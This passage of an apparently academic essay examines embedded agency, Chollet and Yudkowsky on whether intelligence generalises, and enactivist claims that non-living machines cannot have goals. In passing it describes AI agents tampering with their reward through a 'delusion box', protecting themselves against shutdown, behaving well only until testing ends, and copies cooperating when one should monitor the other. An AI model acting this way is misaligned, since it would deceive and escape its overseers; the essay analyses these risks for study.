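The other two subproblems bear more directly on misalignment. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor that still pursues the original agent's goals. An embedded agent's future self also counts as such a successor. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. For example, an agent that builds houses shouldn't create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs.

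Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while confused about what an agent is. They don't predict that a future AI will cause a disaster by being bad at counterfactuals. Like the embodied critics, they think the usual model is wrong, but they see this as a further reason to worry, whereas Heylighen concluded that people needn't.

### What the embedded versions of AIXI prove

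Since then, theorists have tried to put AIXI inside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. A program must now predict actions and observations together, as one stream of data, rather than take the actions as input.

An uncomputable agent produces the actions, so no program in the collection can model them exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In one example, the environment returns whatever the agent does, so that 0 brings 0 and 1 brings 1, a pattern a person would see within a minute. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the record of what came back falls towards zero.

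They also prove that if they rescale the probabilities at each step to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance is an open problem. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that defeat it, so the negative result is weaker than it sounds. Rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death, which is a drawback for this question.

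A second repair deals with agents that must predict each other. If each one does this by running the other's program, neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

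This device makes it possible to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others use. Agents like AIXI can then include one another among their hypotheses. In a known game that repeats forever, these agents converge to a near-equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Agents that don't know the game also converge if they choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as though it were true. All of this is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations, with no way to tell how close they are.

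Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and model agents whose hypotheses are entire universes that include the agent. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so what they learn about themselves can be evidence about others. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, compares 3 with 1, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents converge to best responses to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how alike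 they are. Cooperation between copies is welcome when they are negotiating a climate treaty, but less welcome when one is supposed to be monitoring the other.

These ideal agents can predict themselves, but they still have unlimited computing power, whereas Emmy is smaller than her world. Wyeth and Hutter regard the version with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but say it isn't clear how that agent would handle repeated self-improvement.

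Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed something more radical in 2012, which Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes. In their framework the environment computes the agent, and at every step it may produce a different agent from the one before. The value of a history of agents π₁ … π*ₜ* is

*v*(π₁…π*ₜ*) = Σ ρ(π*ₜ*₊₁ | π₁…π*ₜ*) × [γ*ₜ*₊₁ *u*(π₁…π*ₜ*₊₁) + *v*(π₁…π*ₜ*₊₁)]

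The sum covers every agent the world might produce next, ρ is the probability of each, *u* measures how good the history is, and γ discounts later steps. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value, within some limit on length. An anvil now poses no special difficulty, since a smashed agent is one more thing the world can produce. But using the formula requires knowing ρ, which amounts to knowing how the universe works, and Orseau and Ring admitted that they had little insight into it. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that somebody has to choose the starting program from outside the universe, which means the dualism now applies to the designer instead of the agent.

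### Which way the correction cuts

An agent that knows it is part of the world has a reason to protect itself that Alexei lacks. Hibbard begins with a model in which the agent can't die and its goal can't change, and then drops these assumptions. He argues that agents that account for their vulnerability will choose actions that protect them, and that agents that account for their limited computing power will choose actions that increase it. He calls these "unintended instrumental actions" instead of drives, because the agent takes them only when they raise its expected score. A goal that gave spying and lying low enough scores would rule them out.

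One of Hibbard's proofs shows how much the boundary between agent and world matters. He proves that an agent never changes its own program if it has all the computing power it needs, the world can reach it only through its observations, and it accepts only strict improvements. Such an agent already picks the best option after comparing every possible action and every possible successor, so no other successor could do better. A real machine has too little computing power for the proof to apply, so an upgrade may be worth having.

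Rob B makes the same point about danger. An agent that stayed dualistic might avoid destroying itself, but it would never understand that improving itself changes its later actions, so it would be a poor candidate for runaway self-improvement. On this view, the most worrying machine is one that has stopped being like AIXI. The coffee robot fits this view, since it has no reason to disable a switch it doesn't know about. However, Hibbard's conclusion that agents will protect themselves rests on a verbal argument, which has the gap Thorstad identified between finding something useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences.

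Hibbard reports that Orseau and Ring showed that an agent whose memories are stored in its environment can't always tell whether something has altered them. They constructed a world in which every predictable reward-seeking agent earns nothing, while one that picks at random among four actions earns an average reward of 0.25. Hibbard suggests keeping a small secure memory with codes for checking the rest, and notes that guarding the secure memory would then become another instrumental action.

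Reward tampering is different, because a dualistic agent does it too. If AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it, the button is part of the environment, and Demski and Garrabrant expect AIXI to try to control the button instead of pleasing the programmers. Ring and Orseau studied a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations and rewards before they arrive. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and suppose it earns 0.6 per step honestly and 1 with the box. Looking for the box and using it is worth at least *P*, while doing without it is worth at most 0.6*P* + (1 − *P*). At *P* = 0.5, these bounds are 0.5 and 0.8, so honest work may still be better. At *P* = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.64. The box is the better choice once *P* passes about 0.71, and an agent that explores can become nearly certain that the box exists.

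A deluded agent isn't necessarily dangerous. Hibbard recalls the rats of James Olds and Peter Milner, which could press a lever to send current through wires in their brains. In similar later experiments, rats preferred the current to food until they starved. Such a rat harms only itself, but a machine that expects many years of reward, and knows that people could take the box away or cut the power, has a reason to stop them. Embeddedness makes tampering worse in this respect, because the machine has its own operation to defend as well as the button.

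Hibbard's remedy is to define the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He cares whether his dogs are well, and judges this from his beliefs about them even when they are out of sight, so a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him. He proves that a small agent of this kind does not use its delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers can specify the goal in terms of a model the agent has learned, which is much harder for human welfare than for one hidden variable. Demski and Garrabrant describe how even a correctly specified goal could fail. If the goal is to satisfy what people want, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

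An embedded agent may also contain parts that pursue different goals from its own. Developers often search through a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well, and that program may itself pursue some goal. If the search rewards making pizza, Demski and Garrabrant suggest, the program it finds may simply enjoy kneading dough. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced animals that want many other things. A capable enough program might also behave well only until testing ends, which testing can't completely rule out. Among programs of a given length, some print 1 for a very long time and then print 0, and the longest such wait grows with program length faster than any computable function. That is a worst case, and it is little evidence of how often training produces such a program.

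Placing the agent inside its world also helps the people who have to control it. Engineers can inspect Emmy's memory, retrain her or switch her off, which nobody can do to Alexei. An embedded agent therefore has more reasons to resist people than a dualistic one, but it is less certain to succeed, partly because it can't search every possible future the way AIXI does.

### Embedded without being alive

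Emmy would not satisfy an enactivist. A program that runs on a rented server, reads files about its own design and can edit its own code has much of what Demski and Garrabrant ask for. It is smaller than its world, can reason about itself, and runs on ordinary matter that somebody can damage. But it doesn't make its own parts, and the server keeps running even if the program does nothing. Enactivists reserve cognition for beings that, like a living cell, make their own parts and fall apart if they stop working.

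Embeddedness therefore resolves the complaint that theorists model the agent as outside its world, but not the complaint about borrowed goals. *Embedded Agency* starts from somebody who wants to design an AI system to achieve a real-world goal, and that goal can still be making paperclips. An enactivist can accept the paper and maintain that Emmy has no goals of her own. But Emmy still has a reason to guard her server if she knows where it is and what would happen to the paperclips without it.

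## Whether intelligence can be separated from its situation

Emmy's reason to guard her server matters only if she would be good at guarding it in circumstances nobody had prepared her for. Several premises of the misalignment arguments depend on this kind of competence. The machine has to see what would be useful in an unfamiliar situation, find the changes that raise its score, and get its way when people resist. François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence doesn't transfer to new situations in this way.

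Chollet was attacking the prediction that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until people were far behind. His argument runs:

1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
2. A human brain comes with assumptions about having a human body, and might not survive a few days in the body of an octopus.
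3. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence.
4. So intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment, and at present the environment is what holds people back.
5. So nobody can raise intelligence without limit by improving the brain alone, any more than a faster conveyor belt speeds up a whole factory.

Yudkowsky answered almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. He said he knew of no major writer on the subject, himself and Bostrom included, who thought that problem-solving could work regardless of the environment. He defended a weaker claim, that one system can do well in a very wide range of environments. For example, evolution never prepared people for the Moon, but they can function there. They can do so because the past is still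 a guide to the future on the Moon.

### No free lunch, and a rule that learns

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. Suppose a forecaster has seen a coin land heads twice and has to guess the next flip. If every sequence of three flips counts equally, heads-heads-heads is as common as heads-heads-tails, so a guess of heads is right half the time. The same would be true after a thousand heads in a row.

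The no-free-lunch theorem averages performance over all possible problems, but nobody lives in a world where all problems are equally likely. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) calls this kind of averaging "clearly silly" because it includes every random labelling of pictures, whereas a label that means something to a person, such as "cat", depends on what is in the picture. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that the theorem can't apply to their measure of machine intelligence, because that measure doesn't weight all environments equally. They allow that someone might prove a more general theorem that limits how intelligent an agent can be.

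Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. It starts from the assumption that the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is then

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. The rule doesn't favour heads or tails in advance, yet its estimate approaches the bias of any coin as the flips accumulate. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does better if the coin has that bias, but can do very badly if it doesn't.

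The difference is easy to calculate using a penalty for surprise, measured in bits. A forecaster that gave the outcome probability *p* gets a penalty of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the penalty is 1 bit for a 50 per cent forecast and 2 bits for a 25 per cent forecast. The table shows each rule's extra penalty over 100 flips, compared with the best fixed forecast for those flips.

| Rule | 73 heads | 7 heads | 50 heads |
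|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73 per cent | 0 | 142 | 17 |
| Always 50 per cent | 16 | 63 | 0 |
| Laplace's rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Laplace's rule doesn't have the best score in any column, but it is always close to the best. Even with a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it uses only 3 bits more over a hundred flips than a rule that ignores the evidence.

Some methods are more general than Laplace's. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction, which weights patterns by program length as AIXI does, is more general still. Yudkowsky argues that methods differ in generality once we leave out worlds without patterns.

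Chollet accepted part of this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he writes that the theorem assumes a uniform spread of problems, which doesn't fit our universe. He still regards human intelligence as specialised, just as a very fit person is fit for Earth but not for Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

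Chollet also sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and he allows that machines might cover a broader range of tasks. Given that concession, the theorem has little to do with AI risk. To be dangerous, a machine only has to be better than people at the problems that matter in a conflict with them, all of which arise in a world full of patterns. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem.

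### An octopus body and a childhood in the wild

The octopus example depends on what a human brain expects of its body, such as hands that can grab and eyes mounted on a moving head. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how rigid these expectations are. The motor cortex, which controls movement, may be like the rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Or it may be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73 per cent but can change. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate would fall to 13 per cent. People also have more than a motor cortex. Yudkowsky expects that someone at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as people have learned to fly aeroplanes.

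Chollet implicitly assumes that because any learner needs some experience to get from general expectations to a particular body, it needs a lot. Yudkowsky objects most strongly to this step. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to master an octopus body. The three days are a supposition, and Chollet gives no figure. The octopus example therefore shows that bodies matter to brains that evolved inside them, but not how much a change of body would delay a machine.

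Chollet's evidence about feral children is thin, as he says himself. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute it but explains it differently. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop well without light, because every ancestor grew up with light and there was no selection for developing without it. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so there was no selection for minds that could do without them. The absence of such minds doesn't show that they are impossible, just as the absence of animals with wheels doesn't show that wheels are impossible.

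Yudkowsky's positive example is the board game Go. The program AlphaGo started from a large stock of human games, much as a young player starts from a culture of Go. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system couldn't similarly surpass human ways of reasoning.

But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are complete, a program can easily play millions of games, and every game has a clear result. Chollet's 2019 paper argues that under these conditions even a very crude learner can become highly skilled by storing enough situations and looking up the nearest one. It also describes OpenAI Five, a program that practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't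 champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. In this sense, a program can have very little intelligence however skilled it is. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that skill can substitute for intelligence as long as all the conditions are known. This is some reason to worry less about a machine taking power from people if it has never practised doing so, but little reason to worry less about tasks it can practise, such as breaking into computers.

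Even if children need culture, the argument from feral children doesn't apply well to language models, because they get an enormous amount of written culture during training.

### Whether brains or surroundings hold progress back

Chollet argues that the environment is the bottleneck on what intelligent people can achieve. If intelligence gave power over circumstances, people with exceptionally high IQs would live far outside the normal range and solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, but mostly they don't. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. People have since developed books, mathematics and computers, and Chollet thinks most human problem-solving ability lies in these tools.

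Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" He himself answers that differences among people are tiny compared with possible differences among minds. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster. Nobody could tell from comparing chimpanzees with one another that a related species could walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky also asks, "It can't eat the Internet?" in response to Chollet's claim that a superhuman AI in a human body would achieve no more than a clever person.

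The chimpanzee comparison refutes any argument that would prove too much, but it doesn't tell us how quickly a better mind could make progress. Yudkowsky offers a thought experiment on this. Suppose AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, but their computers stayed the same. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If researchers kept working in the same way and thinking took up a share *s* of their time, the overall speed-up would be

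1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/1000).

A 50-fold speedup then requires *s*, the share of time spent thinking, to be about 0.98. If thinking takes up half the time and waiting for experiments the other half, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed doesn't quite double the pace. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller and quicker experiments, which would help. He and Chollet disagree mainly about how much of the delay lies outside the brain. Chollet believes that most of it does, but neither of them measures it.

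The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why an individual changes history, and cites the case of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, whereas Chollet called it linear. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He also thinks a large simulated population of average people, running at high speed, would accelerate discovery.

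Barak also thinks people have a "nontrivial chance" of creating a technology that eventually destroys them. He objects to imagining it as a new species with a mind, which reminds him of the way people once prayed to the weather. He would rather researchers verified that a system, whether Windows 10 or an AI algorithm, behaves within set limits. His account of the standard fear includes machines becoming conscious, but Bostrom's and Russell's arguments don't depend on that. A program can be harder to confine than a storm because it can search for ways round an obstacle, whether or not it is conscious.

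### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes

In 2017 both sides had to argue from animals, geniuses and board games, but there is now better evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's language model Claude. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a formula's estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis the day after its release.

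Claude learned mostly from text and code, without a childhood of counting pebbles or drawing circles in the sand. Its contribution to the proof therefore refutes the claim that a system needs its own sensorimotor history to do the most demanding abstract work. The proof also makes it hard to maintain that models trained on text produce only plausible sentences, since a plausible but invalid step would have failed the check.

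The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute the claim that intelligence depends on culture and collaboration. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the mathematics and steered the work towards an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude contributed a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the work took months and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Chollet could cite this as an example of a brain, or something like one, working inside a civilisation.

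That defence is weaker for other results. The same report contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. These systems still relied on what mathematicians had written, but they needed very little human guidance. Also, once a model has learned from the written record, a copy on another server has the same knowledge, so relying on civilisation for knowledge doesn't make the model depend on the continued cooperation of living people.

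Mathematics is also where a theorist of embodied cognition would expect a text-trained system to do best, because the subject is already written in symbols and a proof works the same way no matter who writes it. The result is much weaker evidence about competence in kitchens or mines.

### Borrowed experience

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero isn't committed to the claim that the proof refutes. In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), he separates the technological question of whether computers can be intelligent from the scientific question of how people and other animals are intelligent. His main conclusion is that language models can't replace theories of human cognition, which must treat people as embodied, social animals. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he accepts that AI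 is intelligent in the everyday sense, but says that language models need far more training than people do and don't know what their sentences mean.

*It takes a body to understand the world*, an older article in The Conversation about the language model GPT-3, uses the phrase "paper sandwich wrapper" to show what such models might be missing. People know how a wrapper feels and what it weighs, so they can see that it would also work as a ball for a game of hoops or as a cover for their hair. On this view, understanding the phrase depends on having a body that could use the wrapper in these ways.

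But people have also written about wrapping sandwiches, throwing balls of paper and keeping their hair dry. A model trained on that writing can pick up much of what they learned by doing these things. This suggests a better version of the embodied claim, in which people needed bodies to gather the knowledge but language models can learn it from text. This version can be tested, because it implies that models should do worst on things people seldom write down, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe peach, and on situations nobody has been in.

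The misalignment arguments depend more on what a planner knows than on who first learned it. Human writing contains a great deal about off-switches, passwords and power stations. If relying on knowledge borrowed from people is a limitation, it shrinks as people record more of the world, including with cameras and sensors.

*Large Models of What?* (2024) makes a more radical objection, contrasting what language models do with the "precarious embodied" way people take part in language. It argues that engineers and enactivists have sharply different conceptions of language. If taking part in language requires a vulnerable body, a language model can't do it, however well it writes. That may well matter for a theory of language, but it doesn't limit what the model's text can cause when someone acts on it or a computer executes it.

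### Uneven skill and checkable tasks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI combines superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This ability is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions. There is no neutral way to combine them into one score, and humans too would seem unintelligent on a test designed by dolphins.

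One ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions too. Researchers found that some of these classifier errors were consistent responses to features of the picture that people can't see. Likewise, if Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, that wouldn't be evidence that it would be good at running a company.

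Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a machine with uneven abilities is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything, which is how Bostrom defines superintelligence. The misalignment arguments can survive without Bostrom's definition. A system that was superhuman at finding flaws in software but very bad at folding laundry might still do enormous damage. Its weaknesses would help people only if it needed an ability it lacked and people found out in time. Testing is also less reassuring when a system's abilities are uneven, because good behaviour on the tasks people thought to test is weaker evidence of how it will behave on others.

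In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the game of Go are both on the verifiable side, because a machine can check quickly and reliably whether an attempt worked. Nobody can tell that quickly whether a research programme or a change in the law has worked.

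This is the most useful form of the claim that intelligence depends on its situation, and it has little to do with bodies. A system without limbs can improve very fast if its surroundings give it clear answers, and a robot may learn slowly without them. How long the gap will last is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues call their findings first results, plan to repeat the tests with better models and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This is close to Chollet's view of the bottleneck, but they don't share his doubts about the machines.

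A machine trying to take control from people would face both easily verified tasks and open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is easy to verify, since the attacker soon knows whether it has access. Staying in control for years while people try to regain it is much more open-ended, and success at breaking into computers is weak evidence that a machine could do it.

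## Whether a machine that is not alive can have goals

To take and keep control of something, a machine would have to be competent, and most people would add that it would have to want control. Enactivists doubt that a computer can want anything. They think goals come from being alive, and that a machine that isn't alive has only the goals people give it or attribute to it. Some critics of the misalignment arguments conclude that such a machine can't turn against anyone, because it isn't an agent.

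### How a cell comes to have norms

Enactivists start from the single cell. Inside it, a network of chemical reactions makes the cell's parts, including its membrane. Without the membrane, the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use it to explain how something can be good or bad for the cell itself, and not just for a person watching it.

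Each reaction in a cell depends on other reactions and helps to keep others going. Enactivists call this circular organisation operational closure. They also find it in nervous and immune systems, so they needed a wider term than autopoiesis, which Varela reserved for systems that make their own molecules. Only the organisation is closed, since the cell still takes in food and gets rid of waste.

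A cell is also precarious, because its parts keep breaking down and it lasts only as long as it keeps replacing them. The philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted this with a feedback mechanism, which exists whether it is running or at rest. A robot with a flat battery, for example, is still the same robot. Froese and Ziemke derive a first norm from the cell's precariousness: whatever lets the cell carry on is good for it, and whatever destroys it is bad. This norm doesn't depend on anyone having designed the cell, but it is crude, since it treats everything short of death as equally good.

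The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, which is the capacity to notice a drift towards death and counteract it. Suppose a bacterium has 9 units of stored energy, uses 1 a minute and dies when it has 2 left. A merely robust cell would carry on unchanged and die after seven minutes. An adaptive one might respond after four minutes, at 5 units, by swimming until it found sugar. For the adaptive cell, some survivable situations are worse than others, so its norms come in degrees.

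The last step is sense-making, in which the surroundings acquire a meaning for the organism. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote the philosopher Evan Thompson's example of bacteria swimming towards the highest concentration of sugar. Sucrose is the same molecule whatever lives near it, but it is food only for something with the right metabolism. On the enactivist view, the sugar matters to the bacterium because of how the bacterium stays alive, and the simplest form of cognition is dealing with the world in terms of what matters to the organism in this way.

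Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that a system could in principle be precarious and self-producing without having any perspective on the world. They ask readers to judge the claim that such systems do have a perspective by how well it makes sense of the rest of the theory. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory of life but a weak basis for ruling out a danger.

### What an artificial agent would need

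Froese and Ziemke turn the account into two requirements for artificial agents. For its goals to be its own, an agent needs constitutive autonomy, meaning that its own processes produce and sustain it under precarious conditions. It also needs adaptivity, or nothing in its world can matter more or less to it. They consider both necessary and expect researchers to add further requirements. Their design principle for constitutive autonomy is that a system must be able to generate "its own systemic identity at some level of description". This wording doesn't require chemistry, and they leave open whether anything other than a metabolism could meet this requirement.

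Froese and Ziemke don't think giving a robot a drive is enough to give it goals. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke regard talk of its desire to drink as a metaphor at best. They would say the same of a program that is rewarded for charging its battery.

Froese and Ziemke's best example is an imaginary robot on a table. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had proposed that a system is cognitive if it uses what it senses to choose actions that keep it within some limit. Their robot had to keep moving without falling off the edge, and by their definition it was cognitive. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. When it crosses the middle, it stops being cognitive by the same definition, although the rule mattered only to the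 experimenter and nothing has changed for the robot.

The example shows that an observer can invent a goal for almost anything, but not that every goal we attribute to a machine is equally arbitrary. If someone blocks the robot's path and it finds another route to the same side of the table, the rule helps predict what the robot will do next, no matter who wrote the rule.

Froese and Ziemke wanted better scientific models of natural minds. They say that what current robots lack might not matter to engineers, and they draw no conclusion about whether machines are safe.

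### From no life to no danger

Other people do draw that conclusion. Their argument runs:

1. Only a system that produces and maintains itself has goals of its own.
2. Computers and the programs they run don't produce or maintain themselves.
3. So an AI system has no goals of its own, only goals that people give it.
4. Something without goals of its own is a tool and not an agent.
5. So there is no agent to be misaligned, and people needn't fear that AI will turn against them.

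The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger gives the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that every organism has the goal of staying alive, which nobody told it to have, and that an algorithm always acts on somebody else's behalf. People can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. A program does no work to stay in existence, so nothing is at stake for it.

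Jaeger also contrasts cells with computers. Engineers separate software from hardware as completely as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, DNA codes for the enzymes needed to copy and read it, so what looks like the software builds the hardware that runs it. Jaeger concedes that a program can imitate autopoiesis, and that researchers have long been able to simulate self-producing patterns. But he thinks a simulation of a living system would always be incomplete, and that an algorithm would have to make its own hardware to its own specifications to become a real agent. He expects that if artificial general intelligence ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory, and he calls unaligned autonomous AI of this kind "an extremely unlikely scenario".

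Part of this conclusion follows from a definition. Jaeger's list of requirements for general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so a machine that met all the others would still fall short. He accepts that algorithms outperform people at well-defined tasks, including long, intricate mathematical proofs. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three years after he wrote, is therefore compatible with his view, and it shows how capable a system can be while still counting as a mere tool.

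The argument is clearly right that present computers don't produce themselves, but wrong to infer that a machine with no goals of its own can't be misaligned. A system can be misaligned even if its goal came entirely from its makers. The household machine that gave no weight to warmth had only the goal its designers wrote, and it still froze the house. Jaeger says that in machine learning people specify tasks and objectives in a "very implicit and indirect manner". Objectives specified that way can easily differ from what people want.

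Jaeger is also confident because algorithms need people in order to affect the world. A program affects things by influencing its user or through equipment that someone has connected to it. This is true, but once the equipment is connected, people may not check each action before it happens.

Jaeger considers the misuse of present AI systems an urgent problem, wants regulation, and says that people must adjust these powerful tools to human needs. Many alignment researchers would describe their own work in much the same way, though they would probably object to the word "tool".

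### Volition, consciousness and what it is like to be a machine

Three other well-known objections also conclude that there is no agent in the machine to fear, but they don't depend on self-production. Rodney Brooks published one in 2014 as "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", and the philosopher John Searle made another in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered both, and quotes them at length in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

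Brooks argued that people who worry about evil AI underestimate how hard it is to build "sentient volitional intelligence". He thought we would need spectacular luck to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. This leaves open what might happen later. His argument also assumes that an AI needs volition to be dangerously competent. Programs have since become good at mathematics, though no one has shown that they have even a lizard's volition.

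Searle objected in principle that a machine can't destroy us out of malice unless it is conscious, because without consciousness its malice isn't real. In his view, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing. He allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he ruled out computers that set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires.

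In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Rao asks whether there is something it is like to be the machine, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel used about bats. Rao accepts ordinary fears about AI, such as killer drones or trading algorithms that lose billions. He rejects a special fear of superintelligence, which he thinks makes sense only if the machine has experiences of its own. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon parts, and sees no clear reason why its experience must disappear along the way. He therefore grants that a computer might have experiences, but he thinks a system trained on text and pictures from the internet doesn't, because that material doesn't form a coherent world. He thinks a robot with a location and a body to protect would be more likely to have them.

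Jaeger and Rao disagree about where agency begins. Jaeger counts a bacterium as an agent and says agency needs neither cognition nor intention. Rao arbitrarily puts the lower limit of experience at about the level of a salamander. The silicon salamander might pass Rao's test, but it would fail Jaeger's because it doesn't make its own parts.

Rao mocks the idea that looking further ahead makes something more intelligent. By that standard, he says, a printed bus timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead. But a navigation program, unlike a timetable, can find another route when someone closes a road, and for people who want to stop a machine this ability matters more than the number of moves. A reader of Rao's essay asked about AI that had robot bodies and learned to make plans, revise them when they failed and invent new technology. Did Rao think that nobody would build such machines, that they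 wouldn't want to crush humanity or that they wouldn't be able to? Rao's essay answers only part of this. He thinks AI that poses a special problem of alignment is about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real, but he gives no separate argument that an embodied planner would be harmless.

### A missile and a virus

Russell replied to Brooks and others that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well the expected results score on an objective that people have specified. MIRI adds that Bostrom explicitly takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and gives the example of a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush them. Which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, would seem more urgent to that person than whether it literally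 plays chess. Similarly, nobody needed to settle whether the faulty code at the firm Knight Capital wanted anything when, in 2012, it made millions of trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

This is a good reply to Searle, who thought the fear was about malice. It less clearly answers an enactivist, who may say that MIRI and Russell are now discussing effects rather than goals.

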